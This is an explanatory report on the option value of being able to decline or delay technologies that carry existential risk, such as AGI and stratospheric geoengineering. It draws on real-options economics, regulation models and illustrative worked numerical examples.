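# The value of being able to decline or delay a technology that carries existential risk

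## What does it mean to be able to decline a risky technology?

An option to decline a technology is a real ability to refuse or delay it. The value of this option becomes a serious question when a technology promises great benefits but could also end human civilisation or permanently ruin its future. Writers have considered this question for the first atomic bomb, radio messages to possible extraterrestrial civilisations, cooling the planet with particles in the stratosphere, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is competent across a wide range of domains. The tools for answering it come largely from economists, who since the 1960s have studied what people gain by being able to postpone an irreversible decision.

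A parliament can have full legal power to ban a technology and still have no real option to decline it, if a neighbouring country will build the same thing next year and everyone will have to live with the results. An engineer who wishes the company would stop also has no real option unless somebody with authority will act on that wish.

### Existential catastrophe and irreversibility

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could be worth. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *Existential Risks* (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war fought with conventional weapons falls outside the definition because humanity could eventually recover.

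In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom listed four forms an existential catastrophe could take. Humanity might go extinct early. It might survive but stagnate permanently, never reaching technological maturity, Bostrom's term for a level of productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. It might reach maturity in a form that is badly and irreparably flawed, or reach it in good order and ruin its prospects afterwards. On this account, a civilisation that shut itself off from powerful technology for ever would cause an existential catastrophe by declining it, because it would stagnate permanently.

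Philosophers have not settled on a definition of existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023) surveys the candidates in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. They differ partly over whether to judge an event by its actual outcome or by the prospects it leaves at the time. Suppose a plague kills nine people in ten and the survivors' chances look dreadful, but their descendants recover completely. The plague might count as an existential catastrophe if judged by the prospects just after it, but not if judged by its outcome. The case for being able to decline a risky technology rests mainly on the permanence of the harm, and extinction is permanent under either kind of definition.

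An outcome is irreversible when no later effort can restore what it took away. In practice, irreversibility is a matter of degree. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, describe lakes that fill with algae fed by sewage. When the sewage stops, the lake does not recover by the same steps in reverse. Nutrients recycle from the bottom, and the trout return only after many years, or never, because another fish has taken their place. Fisher and Hanemann treat irreversible damage as the extreme case of slow recovery, where recovery takes forever or at least longer than the planning horizon.

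Existential catastrophe is also worse than a dead lake because people survive the death of a lake and can work out what killed it, then treat the sewage before it reaches the next one. After extinction, nobody is left to do that. Bostrom pointed out that people learned to handle recurring dangers, from epidemics to car accidents, by trial and error, and that this method fails against an existential risk because there is no chance to recover from the first error. Precautions therefore have to be good enough the first time. Bostrom later admitted that few institutions can work to that standard, and that clumsy attempts could increase the danger, for instance if governments used speculative threats to excuse aggression or curb civil liberties.

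Risk in this sense depends on what the decision-maker knows. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It could not have done so, but Bostrom counts the test as an existential risk at the time because the decision-makers could not be certain. A delay can therefore give people time to learn that a feared danger does not exist.

### The great downside dilemma

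Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute describes the basic choice in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (2014). A society can use a technology and risk the end of civilisation, or forgo it and live without benefits that would have greatly improved the human condition. Many useful technologies pose no such dilemma, and Baum's examples include the bicycle and nuclear fusion power.

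Baum compares the choice to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars. Most people would refuse, but someone who is broke and has an illness that money could cure might consider it. The appeal of the gamble therefore depends on both the odds and what life would be like without it. Baum asks what humanity should do about an AGI with a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone if, without AGI, humanity had a 60 per cent chance of dying out from some other cause. He gives no answer, but he draws the practical lesson that cutting emissions and relieving poverty could reduce the risk from AGI, since a civilisation in less desperate circumstances has less reason to gamble.

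Baum takes a firmer position on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. If civilisation could survive global warming but would collapse if a cooling programme suddenly failed, he thinks it may be best to abstain, however painful the warming and however unlikely the failure. This is hard to reconcile with the example of the roulette player, whose decision did depend on how bad the alternative was. Taken literally, Baum's view implies that even the smallest chance of collapse outweighs any amount of ordinary suffering, and a reader can accept that the dilemma exists without accepting his solution.

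A choice between only using and forgoing a technology also leaves out the option of deciding later, which Baum himself raises. When he wrote, neither geoengineering nor AGI required a launch decision, and he wanted geoengineering research to go ahead in the meantime to improve the eventual decision.

### Four things that declining can mean

When later decisions are possible, "declining" a technology can mean at least four things: refusing it permanently, postponing it to a set date, postponing it until some condition is met, or withdrawing after starting. These differ in how easy they are to reverse.

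A society that refuses a technology for good has no plan to return to it, as in Baum's abstention from geoengineering. Later generations can usually reverse the decision if the knowledge and industry survive, but nothing compensates the people who went without in the meantime. The refusal becomes irreversible if those who impose it also build a regime that nobody can remove. One route to permanent stagnation that Bostrom mentions is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change, perhaps kept in place by ubiquitous surveillance.

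Postponing a technology until a set date, as with a ten-year moratorium, is the easiest option to undo because it lapses unless somebody renews it. Its weakness is that the date is not tied to safety, so the decision-maker may know no more after ten years than at the start.

Delaying a technology until a condition is met ties the delay to its purpose. For example, Baum reports an argument, which he calls controversial, that nobody should send high-power messages to extraterrestrials until humanity better understands the risks. Whether such a delay ends depends on how the condition is worded and who judges whether it has been met. If no evidence could satisfy the condition, the delay amounts to a permanent refusal.

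Being able to withdraw a technology after starting to use it can be a very poor safeguard. A programme that cools the planet with particles in the stratosphere has to keep replacing them, because they last only about five or ten years. If it stopped abruptly, temperatures would rise quickly towards the level they would have reached without it, perhaps too fast for farmers to know which crops to plant. This gives everyone a strong reason to keep going, but a war or a pandemic could force a halt anyway, and the sudden warming would then hit a population already in trouble. Restarting the programme would not undo the harm done in between. With AGI, nobody would be left to withdraw a system that had already caused an existential catastrophe. Baum also gives the example of the film *Transcendence*, in which people can get rid of an AGI only by giving up the internet too.

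Declining a technology preserves future options only if the world stays in reasonable shape without it. In Fisher and Hanemann's example of a polluted lake, the irreversible harm comes from failing to act. A city can switch off a treatment plant that turns out to be unnecessary, but it cannot bring back the trout if it waits too long to build one.

### Where the idea of option value comes from

In finance, an option is a contract that gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy or sell something at an agreed price. Weisbrod (1964), in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods*, brought the broader idea that people will pay to keep a possibility open into the economics of public goods. He argued that society may do well to subsidise certain goods that private firms cannot supply at a profit. The usual example is a public park, since people who will probably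 never visit it may still be willing to pay something to keep the option of visiting.

Ten years later the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher turned the idea into an argument about time. Dasgupta (2017), in *Kenneth Arrow on Public Goods, Public Policy, and Environmental Economics*, explains it with a forest that a government could clear, say for mining. The government can clear the land now or wait until it has learned whether the forest is worth more standing. If it waits, it can still clear the land later, but once it has cleared the land it cannot bring the old forest back. Clearing today is therefore justified only if the profit also covers the expected loss from having cleared land that later turns out to be worth keeping. The argument requires an irreversible step and uncertainty that will shrink with time. It does not require a decision-maker who dislikes risk, whereas the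 value that economists developed from Weisbrod's idea does.

Claude Henry reached a parallel result in two papers the same year. *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) used the name that stuck, "option value", and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) used the example of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. As Fisher and Hanemann summarise this work, a planner who ignores the prospect of learning more will understate the benefit of preservation and be too inclined to build at once.

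Arrow and Fisher's term was "quasi-option value", which does not always mean the same thing as "option value". In this report, option value means how much better one can expect to do with the ability to wait and decide later than without it. Quasi-option value means the gain from what one learns during a delay, before subtracting what is lost by delaying. It can be positive even when going ahead at once is the right decision.

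The reasoning also applies to a firm considering building a factory it could not resell. Bernanke (1980) argues in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* that such a firm should invest only when delay would cost more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. Dixit and Pindyck developed this into a general theory in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) and wrote a short version for readers trained in the orthodox theory, *The New Option View of Investment* (1995). Economists now call these choices "real options" because they concern assets such as a factory or a forest rather than a share.

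### Two claims under one name

Writers on existential risk took over the phrase "option value" and have used it for two claims that are easy to run together.

One argument from option value is that if humanity survives, later generations can decide what to do with the future, and they may know better than people do now. Bostrom argues that because present ideas of what is valuable may be confused, there is "great option value" in preserving the ability to recognise value and steer towards it. Conceptually's short explainer *What is Option Value?* credits the philosopher Toby Ord with discussing the same point in his book *The Precipice*. The title of *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* summarises one objection.

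The other claim is that it is valuable to be able to decline or delay a dangerous technology before it arrives. This claim is the main subject here, and it more closely resembles Arrow and Fisher's forest example, because it concerns one irreversible step and the chance to learn something before taking it.

Being able to decline a risky technology is different from having a future left to decide about. If humanity is alive and well but caught in a race to develop a technology that nobody can stop, it still has a future to decide about, but it cannot refuse that technology. A world government strong enough to halt any line of research could refuse any technology, but it could also use that power to cause stagnation that would leave later generations with little to decide.

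### What the value depends on

Three questions settle most of the matter: is there something to learn, what does waiting cost, and does one actor's refusal stop the technology?

If nobody learns anything during a delay and nothing becomes safer, the delay only postpones the same risk. Fisher and Hanemann assume that knowledge comes with time or from a separate research programme, whatever the decision-maker does in the meantime. This is plausible for many questions about lakes, but less obviously true of a technology whose dangers become apparent only as people build it.

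Waiting means forgoing a technology's benefits and facing the deaths and other dangers that accumulate during the delay. Baum cites an estimate that the chance of nuclear war is between 0.1 and 1 per cent a year, which makes such a war close to certain over thousands of years if nothing changes. How much a delay matters also depends on whose interests count. Bostrom calls a delay of several million years "brief" because he is considering the whole future of the universe, but a far shorter delay could be too long for a patient waiting for a cure.

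One actor's refusal may not stop a dangerous technology. The textbook forest has a single owner, so the trees stay up if the owner decides not to clear them. Dangerous technologies mostly arise in a multipolar world, where several independent actors can each develop them. Bostrom observes that any state with a space industry could build a defence against asteroids alone, while giving up a dangerous line of research may require every state to join, since a single defector could undo the benefit. Stopping is harder still when the ingredients are in everyday use. Baum notes that AGI might grow out of ordinary computing, which few societies would willingly abandon.

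Tan (2025) points out in *The Suicide Region* that extreme uncertainty is a reason to delay under standard real options theory, yet the United States and China are accelerating their investment in AI. They are doing so while acknowledging that a misaligned AGI, one with goals its makers did not intend, could end in catastrophe. Tan attributes this to preemption, with each side going ahead early so that the other does not get there first.

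## When is the ability to decline worth something to a single decision-maker?

The simplest case has one decision-maker and no rivals, such as a government that alone controls a technology and can release it or hold it back. The government compares its choices by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

### Why an extra choice cannot hurt

If the government is able to decline the technology, it can still go ahead when that looks better, so its best choice cannot be worse than if it had to go ahead. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, makes the same point about the option to postpone a project, which cannot lower expected welfare "because it is only an option, not an obligation".

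This assumes that the government gives up nothing by keeping the ability to decline, that it chooses sensibly, and that nobody else behaves differently because it has that ability. The last assumption may be false if the government has rivals, as a later section discusses.

The ability to decline is worth the difference between the best the government can do with it and the best it can do without it. If the government would go ahead with the technology whatever happened, the ability is worth nothing.

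Learning can change this. Write *a* for an action, *s* for whatever the government finds out before it acts, and u(*a*) for the value of the result. Then:

E[ max over *a* of E[u(*a*) | *s*] ] ≥ max over *a* of E[u(*a*)]

The left side is the expected value of choosing the best action after finding out *s*, and the right side is the value of choosing the best action beforehand. The left side is never smaller, because the government could ignore *s* and do what it would have done anyway, which would give it exactly the right side. Using what it learns can only improve on that. The two sides are equal when the same action is best whatever the government finds out. Information is therefore worth something, in this sense, only if it could change the decision.

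### A worked example

The numbers in this example were made up for this report and are not estimates. Success with the technology is worth 100, a catastrophe is worth −1,000, and carrying on without the technology is worth 0. The chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent.

Going ahead is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45, and declining is worth 0. The government therefore goes ahead, and without further information its ability to decline adds nothing.

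The government might have a safety test that catches 80 per cent of dangerous technologies and wrongly fails 10 per cent of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such technologies, 950 would be safe and 50 dangerous. The test would pass 855 of the safe ones and 10 of the dangerous ones, so a technology that passes has about a 1.2 per cent chance of being dangerous. It would fail 95 safe ones and 40 dangerous ones, so a technology that fails has about a 30 per cent chance of being dangerous. Going ahead after a failed test would be worth about −226, so the government would decline.

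If the government goes ahead only after a pass, it expects 0.855 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 75.5. This is 30.5 more than 45, because the government avoids 40 in expected catastrophe losses and gives up 9.5 in expected benefits when the test fails a safe technology. The government needs both the test and the ability to decline, because if it had to go ahead whatever the result, it would still expect 45.

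A perfect test would raise the expected value to 95, so no information about this technology could be worth more than 50. A poor test may be worth nothing even though it is informative. Suppose the test still catches 80 per cent of dangerous systems but wrongly fails half of the safe ones. Failing the test then raises the chance of danger only from 5 to about 8 per cent. Going ahead is worthwhile when the chance of danger is below one in eleven (about 9.1 per cent), so the government would go ahead whether the system passed or failed.

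If the initial chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, going ahead has an expected value of 90 − 100 = −10. The government does better by declining, so the ability to decline is worth 10 even without a test. With the original test, the government can expect 61.

The size of the catastrophe matters as much as its probability. If the catastrophe is valued at −100,000 and its probability stays at 5 per cent, being able to decline is worth 4,905, but the test adds nothing, because the 1.2 per cent chance of danger that remains after a pass is still far too high. This test can justify going ahead only if the catastrophe is less bad than −8,550. For an existential catastrophe, which many writers consider incomparably worse than any ordinary loss, a test may need to be much better than this one before a pass should change the decision.

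### Two numbers called option value

Suppose that waiting for a test reduces the value of everything that follows by 5 per cent. Waiting and testing is then worth 0.95 × 75.5, or about 71.7. Waiting without learning anything, and then going ahead, is worth 0.95 × 45, or 42.75.

Quasi-option value and option value therefore differ here. Quasi-option value is 71.7 less 42.75, or about 29.0. Option value, as Dixit and Pindyck measure it, is 71.7 less the 45 that the government could get if it had to decide now or never, or about 26.7. The 2.25 difference is what the government would lose by delaying the same decision for no reason.

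| Value lost by waiting | Waiting, no test | Waiting, with test | Quasi-option value | Option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 75.5 | 30.5 | 30.5 |
| 5 per cent | 42.75 | 71.7 | 29.0 | 26.7 |
| 50 per cent | 22.5 | 37.75 | 15.25 | 0 |

In the last row, quasi-option value is positive, but the government should still go ahead at once, because acting now is worth 45 and waiting is worth 37.75. Waiting stops being worthwhile when it reduces the value by more than about 40 per cent.

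Traeger recounts that Anthony Fisher tried in 2000 to show that the two measures were equivalent, and that Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that they were not. The OECD calls the measures' overlapping names confusing in its account of cost-benefit analysis. Online guides sometimes define real option value as the value of waiting minus the value of going ahead. This subtraction gives −7.25 in the last row of the table, but an option cannot have a negative value if its holder may ignore it. Traeger's definition gives zero for that row.

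The same shortcut, subtracting the value of going ahead from the value of waiting, also overstates the value of being able to wait when going ahead is worse than refusing. With a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, waiting for the test is worth about 58 and going ahead is worth −10, so the shortcut gives 68. But a government that had to decide now or never would refuse and get 0, so being able to wait adds only 58. The remaining 10 is the value of being able to refuse at all. The value of being able to decline or delay, compared with being forced to go ahead, includes both.

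A planner who knows only the quasi-option value can make the opposite mistake and go ahead when waiting is better. In the example with a 5 per cent delay cost, the quasi-option value is 29.0, which is less than the 45 from going ahead. Traeger shows that the planner must also count the simple option value, which is what the project would still be worth if postponed without learning. Adding this 42.75 to the 29.0 gives the full value of waiting, 71.7.

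### Learning by waiting

In the example, the government gets its information from an existing test. For a new technology, it matters a great deal whether information arrives over time or only through use.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) works out what a government should do if information arrives over time. In its model, each of many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose quality grows faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have very harmful uses. If it does, the disaster arrives at a random time. Sectors that have already switched then suffer damage in proportion to the new technology's quality, and some of them cannot switch back.

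In the model, each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. Let μ be the current probability that there will ever be a disaster, and λ the rate at which it would arrive. As long as no disaster happens, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). If μ starts at 20 per cent and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, μ falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without one and about 3 per cent after 40.

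A sector should switch when the extra output outweighs the risk of getting stuck. Let O and N be its yearly output with the old and new technologies, and D the yearly damage it would cause with the new one after a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman's condition for switching comes to:

N − O > μλη × [ O/(ρ − gO) + (D − N)/(ρ − gN) ]

The left side is this year's gain. On the right, μλ is the chance per year that a disaster strikes, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back afterwards. The term in square brackets is the loss from being stuck with the new technology forever, since the sector gives up the old output and does more damage than its new output is worth. The discount rate ρ sets how much less future output counts than present output, and gO and gN are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

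As μ falls and the new technology's lead over the old one grows, more sectors meet the condition and switch, from the least dangerous to the most dangerous. Adoption is therefore gradual and typically convex, meaning it starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. Acemoglu and Lensman show that adoption accelerates when the new technology's growth advantage is below a ceiling that rises without limit over time.

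They find, surprisingly, that a technology that improves faster may call for slower adoption. One reason is that damage is proportional to quality, so the damage also grows faster. The other is that most of the technology's benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay gives up only a small part of them.

This effect can be strong. In the earlier working-paper version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) set the discount rate at 4 per cent and tried growth rates of 2.6 and 3.8 per cent for the new technology. The formula divides the yearly net damage by ρ − gN, the discount rate minus the growth rate, which multiplies the damage by about 71 at the slower growth rate and by 500 at the faster one. They assumed a 20 per cent initial chance of disaster, damage of one to five times a sector's output, and an even chance that a sector could not switch back. Under these assumptions, full adoption took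 about 40 years with slower growth and almost 60 with faster growth.

These figures are illustrative, not a forecast. In the faster case the growth rate is only 0.2 percentage points below the discount rate, so a slightly different discount rate would change the answer a lot. The result about faster growth holds only if damage after a disaster exceeds the technology's benefits. Even then, it may not hold in the early years, when faster growth mainly makes the new technology more attractive.

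More importantly for existential risk, society in this model survives the disaster and can respond. Sectors that have not adopted the technology carry on as before, and some that have adopted it switch back. Adopting it sector by sector is prudent because it limits how much of the economy can be stuck with the technology after a disaster. If using the technology in one sector could kill everyone, starting with one sector would give no such protection. There would still be a reason to wait only if people could learn about the danger before anyone used the technology.

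Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about a technology's risks at the same speed however many sectors have switched to it, even if none has. They defend this as a simplification, since people may recognise many misuses of a technology before it is widespread. But they acknowledge that early adoption could speed up learning or increase the risk.

### Learning by use

The economist Joshua Gans (2024) shows how much depends on that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. He supposes that people can discover a technology's harms only by using it. A planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in the first of two periods, from not at all to fully. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out by the second period equals the share adopted, so only full adoption is certain to reveal whether AI is harmful, and the planner learns nothing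 without adopting it.

If the planner can reverse adoption, learning gives a reason to adopt faster. Suppose, again only for illustration, that AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, has a 30 per cent chance of being harmful, and does damage of 4 per period if it is. Full adoption in the first period has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2, so a planner who could learn nothing would refuse. But a planner who adopts can stop after discovering harm, or keep the benefit after discovering none. If the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first, that later benefit is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.63. Subtracting the first-period loss of 0.2 leaves the trial worth 0.43, so the planner should go ahead. Learning raises the chance of harm above which the planner should refuse from 25 per cent to about 39 per cent.

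If the planner cannot reverse adoption, the same trial loses 0.38, because society has to live with any harm in the second period too. Partial adoption can still be best, though. If the chance of harm is 26 per cent, just above the level at which the planner would refuse if it could not learn anything from adopting, the best first step is to adopt the technology in a little under half of its possible uses. This risks some permanent harm but may reveal enough to justify full adoption later.

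Gans compares learning by use with what he calls lab learning, in which evidence arrives without adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman assume lab learning. The table compares his results for adoption in the first period with a world in which the planner cannot learn. A planner is optimistic if they would adopt AI even without learning, and pessimistic otherwise.

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
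|---|---|---|
| Learning by use | Faster | Slower if optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
| Lab learning | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

Very pessimistic planners still adopt nothing, even when they could learn by use. The journal that published Gans's work summarized it more boldly. According to Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, if people can assess harms only in the real world, "the precautionary argument is turned on its head". That fairly describes the case where adoption is reversible, but when it is irreversible, an optimistic planner should still slow down. The people in charge of a promising technology are often optimists.

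Gans writes about job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, and says that worries about catastrophe mostly concern artificial general intelligence rather than the AI of the time. A government can observe job losses and respond to them, and the result depends on that ability to respond.

The same limit applies to Gans's work on how governments should steer research. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans 2024) again assumes that people learn about harm by using a technology. It finds that making developers liable for harm afterwards often works better than banning a line of research in advance. It also finds that it can make sense to put more research into a leading technology that may be harmful, because a sufficiently improved version could be worth using despite the harm. Its examples include leaded petrol and the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer, both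 of which governments eventually restricted. Neither recommendation applies to a technology that might cause extinction, because nobody would be left to sue the developer and no improvement in the product would make up for the loss.

### Learning by both, with time to make things safer

Most technologies reveal some of their dangers with time and others through use. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model both kinds of learning. Their developer can scale up a technology but never scale it back down, and learns from each increase in scale and from each period that passes. Keeping the scale low at first preserves the option to stop if bad news arrives, but society gives up some benefits in the meantime if the news turns out to be good.

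One recommendation is that the regulator cap how far the technology may scale up in each period and adjust the cap as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it ran the project itself. If the developer knows something the regulator does not and chooses to go more slowly, the regulator is no worse off.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also point out that a delay can make a technology safer as well as better understood, since researchers may find technical fixes and governments may pass laws. Waiting then has added value even if nobody learns anything more about the original danger. In the running example, suppose that there is no test, and that a delay loses 5 per cent of the value but cuts the chance of catastrophe from 5 to 3 per cent. Going ahead after the delay is worth 0.95 × (97 − 30), or about 63.7, compared with 45 for going ahead at once. The government gains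 about 18.7 by waiting, even though it goes ahead in every case.

In Arrow and Fisher's forest, waiting is useful because the owner may decide not to clear the trees. The benefit is somewhat different when a government postpones a technology to make it safer. The government needs the ability to delay even if it never intends to refuse the technology.

### When the developer decides

The rule that information cannot hurt applies to someone who bears all the consequences of the decision. A company that develops a dangerous technology bears only some of them, so extra information can make society worse off.

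A modified version of the running example shows how. The initial chance of catastrophe is now 15 per cent, and a catastrophe counts as −600 for the developer but −1,000 for society. Going ahead is worth 85 − 90 = −5 to the developer, so it declines. Suppose the developer then gets a weak test that catches only 20 per cent of dangerous systems and wrongly fails 10 per cent of safe ones. If the technology passes, as it usually does, the developer is just reassured enough to go ahead. The plan of going ahead only after a pass is worth 4.5 to the developer but −43.5 to society, which would have been safer without the test because the developer would have declined.

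Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) study a more general form of this problem in *Robust Technology Regulation*. Their firm learns more than the regulator and is less averse to risk, perhaps because it does not bear all the harm or because it is in a race. They find that the worst kind of learning for society is "weak optimism", in which the firm becomes slightly more confident at each step as long as nothing goes wrong. Its confidence rises just enough for it to keep going, while a regulator with the same evidence would have stopped.

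They expect weak optimism wherever harm comes in rare, extreme events, such as a pandemic from biotechnology or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, because most of the time there is nothing alarming to see. They contrast this with the view of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the best way to make an AI system safe is to release it gradually and learn from experience. In their model, a firm that learns a little this way can produce a worse result than a firm that learns nothing.

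The proposed remedy is a hard limit on how far the firm may develop or deploy the technology, with no extra tax below the limit. The regulator raises or lowers the limit as its own evidence changes. Below the limit, the firm can act on what it knows, and if it chooses to stop, the regulator would have wanted it to stop too. Once it reaches the limit, the firm cannot go further, however confident it becomes. A tax gives weaker protection because a confident enough firm may pay it and continue.

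This is a theoretical result about the worst case, and Koh and Sanguanmoo do not measure how often firms fall into weak optimism. But it shows that the value of being able to decline depends on who can do so. If only the developer can decline, society may get little from it.

### When the first failure may be the last

In Gans's model, using a technology to learn about it is worthwhile because the planner can stop after discovering harm. Bostrom argued that this kind of trial and error fails against an existential risk.

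Suppose the government in the running example tries to learn whether the technology is safe by using it at full scale. There is a 95 per cent chance that the trial succeeds and the government learns that the technology was safe, and a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe that leaves nobody to use the information. The trial is worth 45, the same as going ahead, because running it means going ahead. The government learns the result only after taking the risk, so the information comes too late to affect the decision to take it.

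A clean record is weaker evidence of safety when the risk is existential than when it is ordinary. Any society that is still around to check its record will find no existential catastrophe in it, whether the technology was safe or the society was lucky. Evidence from tests and near misses is more useful, because these can turn out badly without killing anyone.

Learning by trying can help only if the trial is much less dangerous than full deployment and still reveals something about it. In an opinion article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) proposes more small experiments instead of a pause, so that people can identify harms while they can still limit the damage. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a two-stage version. The regulator first decides whether to allow a new algorithm's release at once or require a trial in a sandbox, a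 restricted setting for experiments. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether the developer may release the algorithm or must withdraw it.

### Do small trials reveal large dangers?

A small trial can be safe and still reveal little about the full-scale technology. Suppose the test in the running example is a small trial that harms nobody. It catches 80 per cent of the dangerous systems whose faults show up at small scale and none of those whose faults appear only at full scale. If the two kinds are equally common, the trial catches only 40 per cent of all dangerous systems. The expected value falls from 75.5 to 55.5, or about 52.7 after the 5 per cent loss from delay, so waiting gains 7.7 instead of 26.7. If fewer than about 30 per cent of dangerous systems show their faults at small scale, the trial is not worth the delay.

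A government that overrates its trial may do worse than one with no trial. Suppose the initial chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, so the government should decline unless it learns more. It believes its trial catches 80 per cent of dangerous systems. But only a fifth of dangerous systems show their faults at small scale, so the trial catches just 16 per cent. The government will go ahead if the system passes. Before any cost of delay, this plan is worth 81 − 84 = −3, compared with 0 from declining. The inequality at the start of this section assumes that the decision-maker knows how reliable the information is.

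How well a trial's results carry over to wide use depends on the technology. Gans notes that people routinely test drugs, building materials and other physical products before wide use, and that this works when the same process occurs inside and outside the laboratory. He is more doubtful about trials of AI that interacts with human behaviour. A small study might find that AI tools discourage students by making assessment harder, but miss the new ways of learning that would develop once everyone had the tools. A social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial but change behaviour when millions of people use it.

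In their paper on speed limits, Koh and Sanguanmoo raise the related difficulty that later news can change what earlier small-scale results meant. A trial may have looked reassuring only because nobody yet knew what to look for, or because a side effect takes years to appear at any scale. They therefore drop the assumption, often made in the mathematics of learning from two sources, that the sources give independent information.

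The problem is worst when the danger comes from the capability of the full system. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage, which is plausible for AI. A weak system may behave well in a trial because it cannot do serious harm, and its good behaviour is then poor evidence about a stronger one. Developers can approach the full system by making each trial a little larger than the last, and each step probably tells them more about the next. But the trials become more dangerous as they become more informative, and at some point the next one could itself cause the catastrophe. Tests that do not require running the technology at full strength avoid this problem. A later section describes Bostrom's model of safety testing, which addresses how long it is worth waiting for such tests to improve.

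## How far does the comparison with financial options hold?

In the examples so far, the government waited for the result of a single test. News about a technology more often arrives gradually. Financial economists developed the theory of options for choices made as such news comes in, and it includes a rule for how good a project has to look before anyone should commit to it.

### How a call option works

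A call option is the right to buy something at a set price. Suppose a share trades at 100, and an investor pays 5 for the right to buy it for 110 at any time in the next year. The 5 is the price of the option, the 110 is the strike price, and the end of the year is the expiry date. If the share rises to 140, the investor can buy it for 110 and sell it for 140, making a profit of 25 after subtracting the 5 paid for the option. If the share falls to 60, the investor lets the option lapse and loses 5, whereas somebody who had bought the share at 100 would have lost 40.

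In finance, exercising a call option means going ahead and buying the share, whereas in this report a government exercises its option to decline by refusing or delaying the technology.

*A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment* (Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal, 1997) compares a firm's chance to make an irreversible investment to a call option. The comparison can extend to a risky technology.

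| Call option on a share | Risky technology |
|---|---|
| Share price | What the technology would be worth if society went ahead now (V) |
| Strike price | The cost of going ahead, which society cannot get back (I) |
| Dividends, which the option holder does not receive | Benefits lost during each year of waiting |
| Price of the option | The cost of keeping the choice open, such as paying for inspectors or the means to enforce a ban |
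| Expiry date | The moment when refusing stops being possible |

The possible catastrophe is the hardest part to fit into the comparison. We can count the expected harm as a cost of going ahead, like the strike price. In the running example, the expected benefit is 95 and the expected loss from catastrophe is 50, so V is 1.9 times I. But an option contract fixes the strike price, while estimates of harm change with the evidence. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) partly addresses this by letting both the benefits and the cost vary randomly. For parameter values that McDonald and Siegel consider reasonable, an investor should wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

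### When to go ahead

Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a project is worth doing as soon as V exceeds I. But going ahead also uses up the option to wait, so V has to cover the loss of that option too. Dixit and Pindyck's rule is to go ahead only when V reaches a higher threshold, V*:

V* = [b/(b − 1)] × I

b = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²}

Here r is the interest rate and δ is the payout rate, the benefits lost in a year of waiting, as a share of V. The volatility σ measures how much V typically moves in a year. The formula assumes that the option never expires and that V moves continuously and at random, by amounts proportional to its size.

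The following figures are this report's own calculations, using illustrative inputs. If the interest rate and payout rate are both 4 per cent and volatility is 20 per cent, b is 2 and the threshold is 2.0 times the cost. If volatility rises to 40 per cent, b falls to about 1.37 and the threshold rises to about 3.7 times the cost.

Dixit and colleagues explain the rule as a trade-off between a larger gain and an earlier one, much like a shop's choice between a high price and high sales. Suppose the cost is 100, V is also 100 today, and volatility is 20 per cent. An investor who waits for V to reach 150 gains 50, but this is worth only about 50 × 0.44 = 22 today, because the gain comes later and V may never get that high. The best plan is to wait for 200, which is worth 100 × 0.25 = 25 today. Waiting for 300 is worth only about 22, because the larger gain is much less likely to arrive soon.

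An investor who follows this rule often never goes ahead. When the interest and payout rates are equal, the formula assumes that V has no trend on average, so a project that starts at 100 has only an even chance of ever reaching 200. The threshold also depends heavily on the cost of waiting. If the payout rate is 8 per cent instead of 4, the threshold falls to about 1.4 times the project's cost. If waiting costs nothing, the investor should wait for ever, however high V rises.

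### Why uncertainty favours waiting

Uncertainty makes waiting more valuable because someone who waits can decline the technology if it turns out badly. Suppose a technology costs 100, and next year people will learn whether it is worth 200 or 60, with equal odds. Ignoring interest, going ahead now has an expected value of 30. Waiting, and going ahead only if the technology turns out to be worth 200, has an expected value of 50, so waiting gains 20. Now suppose the two possible values are 240 and 20. Going ahead now still has an expected value of 30, but waiting has an expected value of 70, so it gains 40.

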